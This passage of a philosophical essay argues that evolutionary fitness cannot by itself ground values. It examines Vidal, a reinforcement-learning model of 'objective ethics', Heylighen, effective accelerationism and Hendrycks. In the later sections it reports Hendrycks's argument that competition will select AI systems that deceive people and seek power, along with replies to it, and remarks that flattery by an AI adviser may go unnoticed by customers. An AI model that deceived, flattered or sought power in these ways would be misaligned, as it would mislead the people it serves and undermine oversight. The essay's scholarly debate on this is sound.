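Vidal then writes that fitness is "tautologically a good value, because it implies survival". He measures fitness as the number of agents in the future divided by the number now, so 100 rabbits that become 150 have a fitness of 1.5. This implies, almost by definition, that some rabbits survived or at least left young, but it doesn't imply that the outcome is good. More rabbits can ruin a farmer's pasture, as they have in Australia.

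Vidal supports this step with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that if ethical behaviour were self-defeating even in the long run, we would eventually call it foolish. But "self-defeating" can mean either defeating one's own purpose or harming oneself. A man who gambles to pay off his debts and ends up owing more is foolish because he defeats his own purpose. Maximilian Kolbe achieved his purpose when he gave up his life to save a fellow prisoner.

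Vidal recognises that fitness depends on the level of selection, the kind of thing whose survival is being counted, such as cells, individuals or groups. These levels can conflict. If a million cancer cells become two million in a month, the cells have a fitness of 2 by his measure, though they may be killing the patient. Vidal says we must state which level we want to promote. Biologists can measure fitness at each level, but they can't show by measurement that the patient matters more than the tumour. We side with the patient because she, unlike the cells, can enjoy her life.

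Vidal then describes six trade-offs that organisms face. For example, ants that follow an old scent trail exploit food the colony has already found, while ants that wander off may find more. The balance depends on how quickly the scent evaporates. He concedes that such knowledge helps us adapt "for any purpose". It therefore supplies means rather than ends, as did the advice of Prior's expert in biological strategy.

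Vidal looks for goals in the direction of evolution, as Julian Huxley had. He adopts Richard Dawkins's definition of progress, by which a lineage progresses when it becomes better adapted to its way of life, and adds evidence that cooperation has increased and human societies have become less violent. By Dawkins's definition, tapeworms progress as their hooks improve. Peace is a better goal, but if violence had been increasing for a thousand years, we would have more reason to work for peace.

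Vidal concludes that the ultimate good is "the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process". Because our universe will eventually die, he hopes that intelligent beings will learn to make new ones in which evolution can go on. The circular-purpose objection applies to this unless the process is good in itself. A thought experiment can test whether it is. In one universe, parasites and their hosts evolve forever and nobody enjoys anything. In another, people live well for a billion years and then die out. Only the first contains Vidal's ultimate good. He could reply that he also wants cooperation and wisdom to develop, but then these, rather than its endlessness, would explain why his future is worth having.

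### Survival as a reward

Even if we agreed that survival was the highest value, we would still have to work out what it requires of us. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, proposed a mathematical model that could in principle do this. They borrowed it from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the model, a person in state s chooses an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), which is a number. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy π, starting from state s₀, is

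V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ · R(s₁, a₁) + γ² · R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the expected value, used because chance partly determines what happens, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By a standard theorem, a best policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are finite. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho call this policy an objective ethics. They say that if the reward is survival, there is an objective policy that gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

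However, the theorem holds for any reward. Suppose a woman sees a stranger's child drowning. If she jumps in, she has a 5% chance of dying and a 90% chance of saving the child, who will otherwise die. If the reward is 1 for her own survival, she should stay on the bank, because staying scores 1 and jumping scores 0.95. If the reward is 1 for each person who survives, she should jump, because jumping scores 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85 and staying scores 1. Each answer is objectively correct for its reward, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether the child's survival should count.

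Choosing the discount factor, γ, is also a moral choice, because no fact about evolution determines how much we should care about people fifty years from now. If γ is 0.9 a year, humanity's survival fifty years from now counts for about 0.5% as much as its survival today. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 60% as much.

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho partly concede the point. They note that egoism and utilitarianism correspond to different rewards, and they write that "the main point where reflection is needed is the reward function". They suggest that organisms might have a built-in reward, since people commonly regard survival and reproduction as a living being's ultimate goal. But a built-in reward would only show what organisms pursue, and the argument would still need the bridge premise that people ought to pursue it.

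*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on teaching human values to AI systems, objects to this kind of procedure in general, arguing that assuming a moral framework and using data to fill in the details "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) avoids this mistake in its model of how social arrangements persist. It accepts that an arrangement can be stable in evolution and still morally objectionable, and holds that connecting survival with rightness takes "a bridge premise, not a theorem". It proposes separately that the consent of those affected matters morally.

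Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho also argue that people can learn the best policy from experience. This is hard to believe when the reward is survival, because their theorem about trial and error requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely many times. Nobody could learn this way which mushrooms are deadly, and humanity cannot learn this way which of its actions would cause its extinction.

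### The bitter berry

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector" to explain how animals avoid many poisons. A vicarious selector is an inner mechanism that stands in for natural selection. Suppose that the poisonous berries in a forest tend to be bitter. Animals that swallow them die, while an animal that dislikes bitterness spits them out, survives, and passes the dislike on to its young. The inherited dislike then acts as a vicarious selector by stopping later generations from eating the berries before the poison can kill them.

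The substitute is imperfect because the tongue detects bitterness rather than poison, so an animal may still eat a sweet fruit that kills it. Selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, and over time it adds further selectors. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, but an animal that can recognise the bush doesn't need to touch it. Even bacteria have a simple version of this, since they change direction when food gets scarcer.

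Heylighen calls the distinction between what helps and what threatens an organism's survival, growth and reproduction "the origin of value". This could mean that selection explains why animals like some things and dislike others, or that things are good because they promote fitness. A taste for sweet berries supports only the first reading. A man who puts calorie-free sweetener in his coffee gets exactly what he wanted, even though his liking for it is a mistake by the standard of fitness.

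The paper mostly explains values, using fitness to define when a selector has done its evolutionary job, much as Wright and Millikan did with the heart. Heylighen draws the values he recommends from other sources. He wants AI systems to apply ethical norms, and his models of moral reasoning are Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on rules one could will everyone to follow, and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of how people progress from self-interest to universal principles. He also says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance, and he is glad to conclude that AI systems lack these traits because people select the systems for usefulness. He evidently does not think that whatever natural selection promotes is good.

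In 1993, Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin had gone further, deriving the ultimate good "as the continuation of the process of evolution itself" in a passage that Vidal quotes with approval. The berry story does not support that claim. An animal spits out a berry to get rid of a nasty taste, and evolution would continue even if the animal's whole species died out.

### Helping evolution along or resisting it

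Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, including AI, as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to give it a basis in physics, starting from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. On their reading, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too dispersed to use). Because living things do this well, Jezos and bayeslord regard evolution as a special case of the principle. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that serves the same process. They say e/acc aims to help accelerate this process as well as acknowledge it, and to follow the "will of the universe".

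In the physics, "favours" only means "makes more probable", but people can obey or defy a will. Wallace complained in 1866 that similar language about nature misled Darwin's readers. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. If the universe's tendencies were a guide to conduct, it would be hard to fault the doctor's reasoning.

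*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) takes the same step when it describes the growth of complex systems as one of the "physical imperatives of the universe" and concludes that nobody should halt it. But Mill's account of natural laws implies that a government would break no law of physics by halting this growth.

The same physics has inspired the opposite advice. Vidal discusses Robert Freitas's principle that living beings should always act to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Freitas stresses the order that living things build, while the e/acc text stresses the energy they use up. Organisms maintain their own order by giving off heat and waste, so they do both, and thermodynamics is no basis for admiring one more than the other.

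Jezos and bayeslord do seem to have a value premise of their own, because they want consciousness and intelligence to spread to the stars. They tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, which they expect to be at an evolutionary disadvantage. That prediction could be wrong. If unconscious machines proved better at capturing energy, a follower of the universe's will would have to welcome them. Anyone dismayed by that outcome must value consciousness for itself, and has only been trusting evolution to deliver it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading*, whose writer shares much of the movement's outlook, rejects the idea that we can "extract an ought from this is".

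*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), by contrast, uses evolutionary biology to challenge the assumption that general intelligence is valuable. Its argument also needs a bridge premise. If intelligence shortened a species' existence, it would be a poor means of survival, but a few thousand years of science and music might still be valuable.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees with the accelerationists that selection acts on more than living things, but regards this as a danger. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions because they differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, while a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more ways to make money, so other companies copy it. Hendrycks concludes that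 competition will tend to produce systems that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody set out to build them.

Both Hendrycks and the accelerationists cite the "fundamental theorem" of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, under which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. For example, if two equally common variants have fixed fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, their mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. In one generation the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean, or about 0.009. If the fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.8, the mean is the same but the variance is 0.09, so the rise is nine times as large. The accelerationists infer that governments should not reduce variety by over-regulating technology. Hendrycks infers that a varied population of AI systems will adapt and spread more easily, which worries him. The theorem does not establish whether anyone will be better off when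 the fitter systems have spread.

Hendrycks draws ethical conclusions from facts about evolution by way of the premise that wellbeing matters. He argues that people who welcome AI as humanity's successor conflate evolution with progress and goodness, when maximising fitness need not maximise a species' happiness. Arms races between organisms cause suffering and often leave them no better off than their ancestors, and he thinks AI systems in such conflicts might suffer too. He therefore wants people to counteract selection, as T. H. Huxley did. But his case depends on what he expects selection to produce, so if he expected it to produce kind and happy creatures, he would have no reason to resist it.

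Whether selection will make AI systems selfish is a question of fact. Hendrycks argued that it will, but Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), found his argument uncompelling as it stands. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and they compare the development of AI with the domestication of animals, in which people can select for docility. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still calls selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", and says that it works in computers as well as in living things. The dispute is therefore largely about how much control people have over which systems spread. Hendrycks had pointed out that a system may spread because it merely appears useful. Flattery in an AI adviser may be harder to select against than aggression in a bull, because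 the customer may never find out about it.

Even complete control over selection would not make its results good. Breeders have produced both sheepdogs and fighting dogs. In each case the dogs that best suited the breeder left the most puppies, so they were the fittest in the biological sense. Anyone who thinks it was better to breed the sheepdogs is judging by a standard other than fitness.
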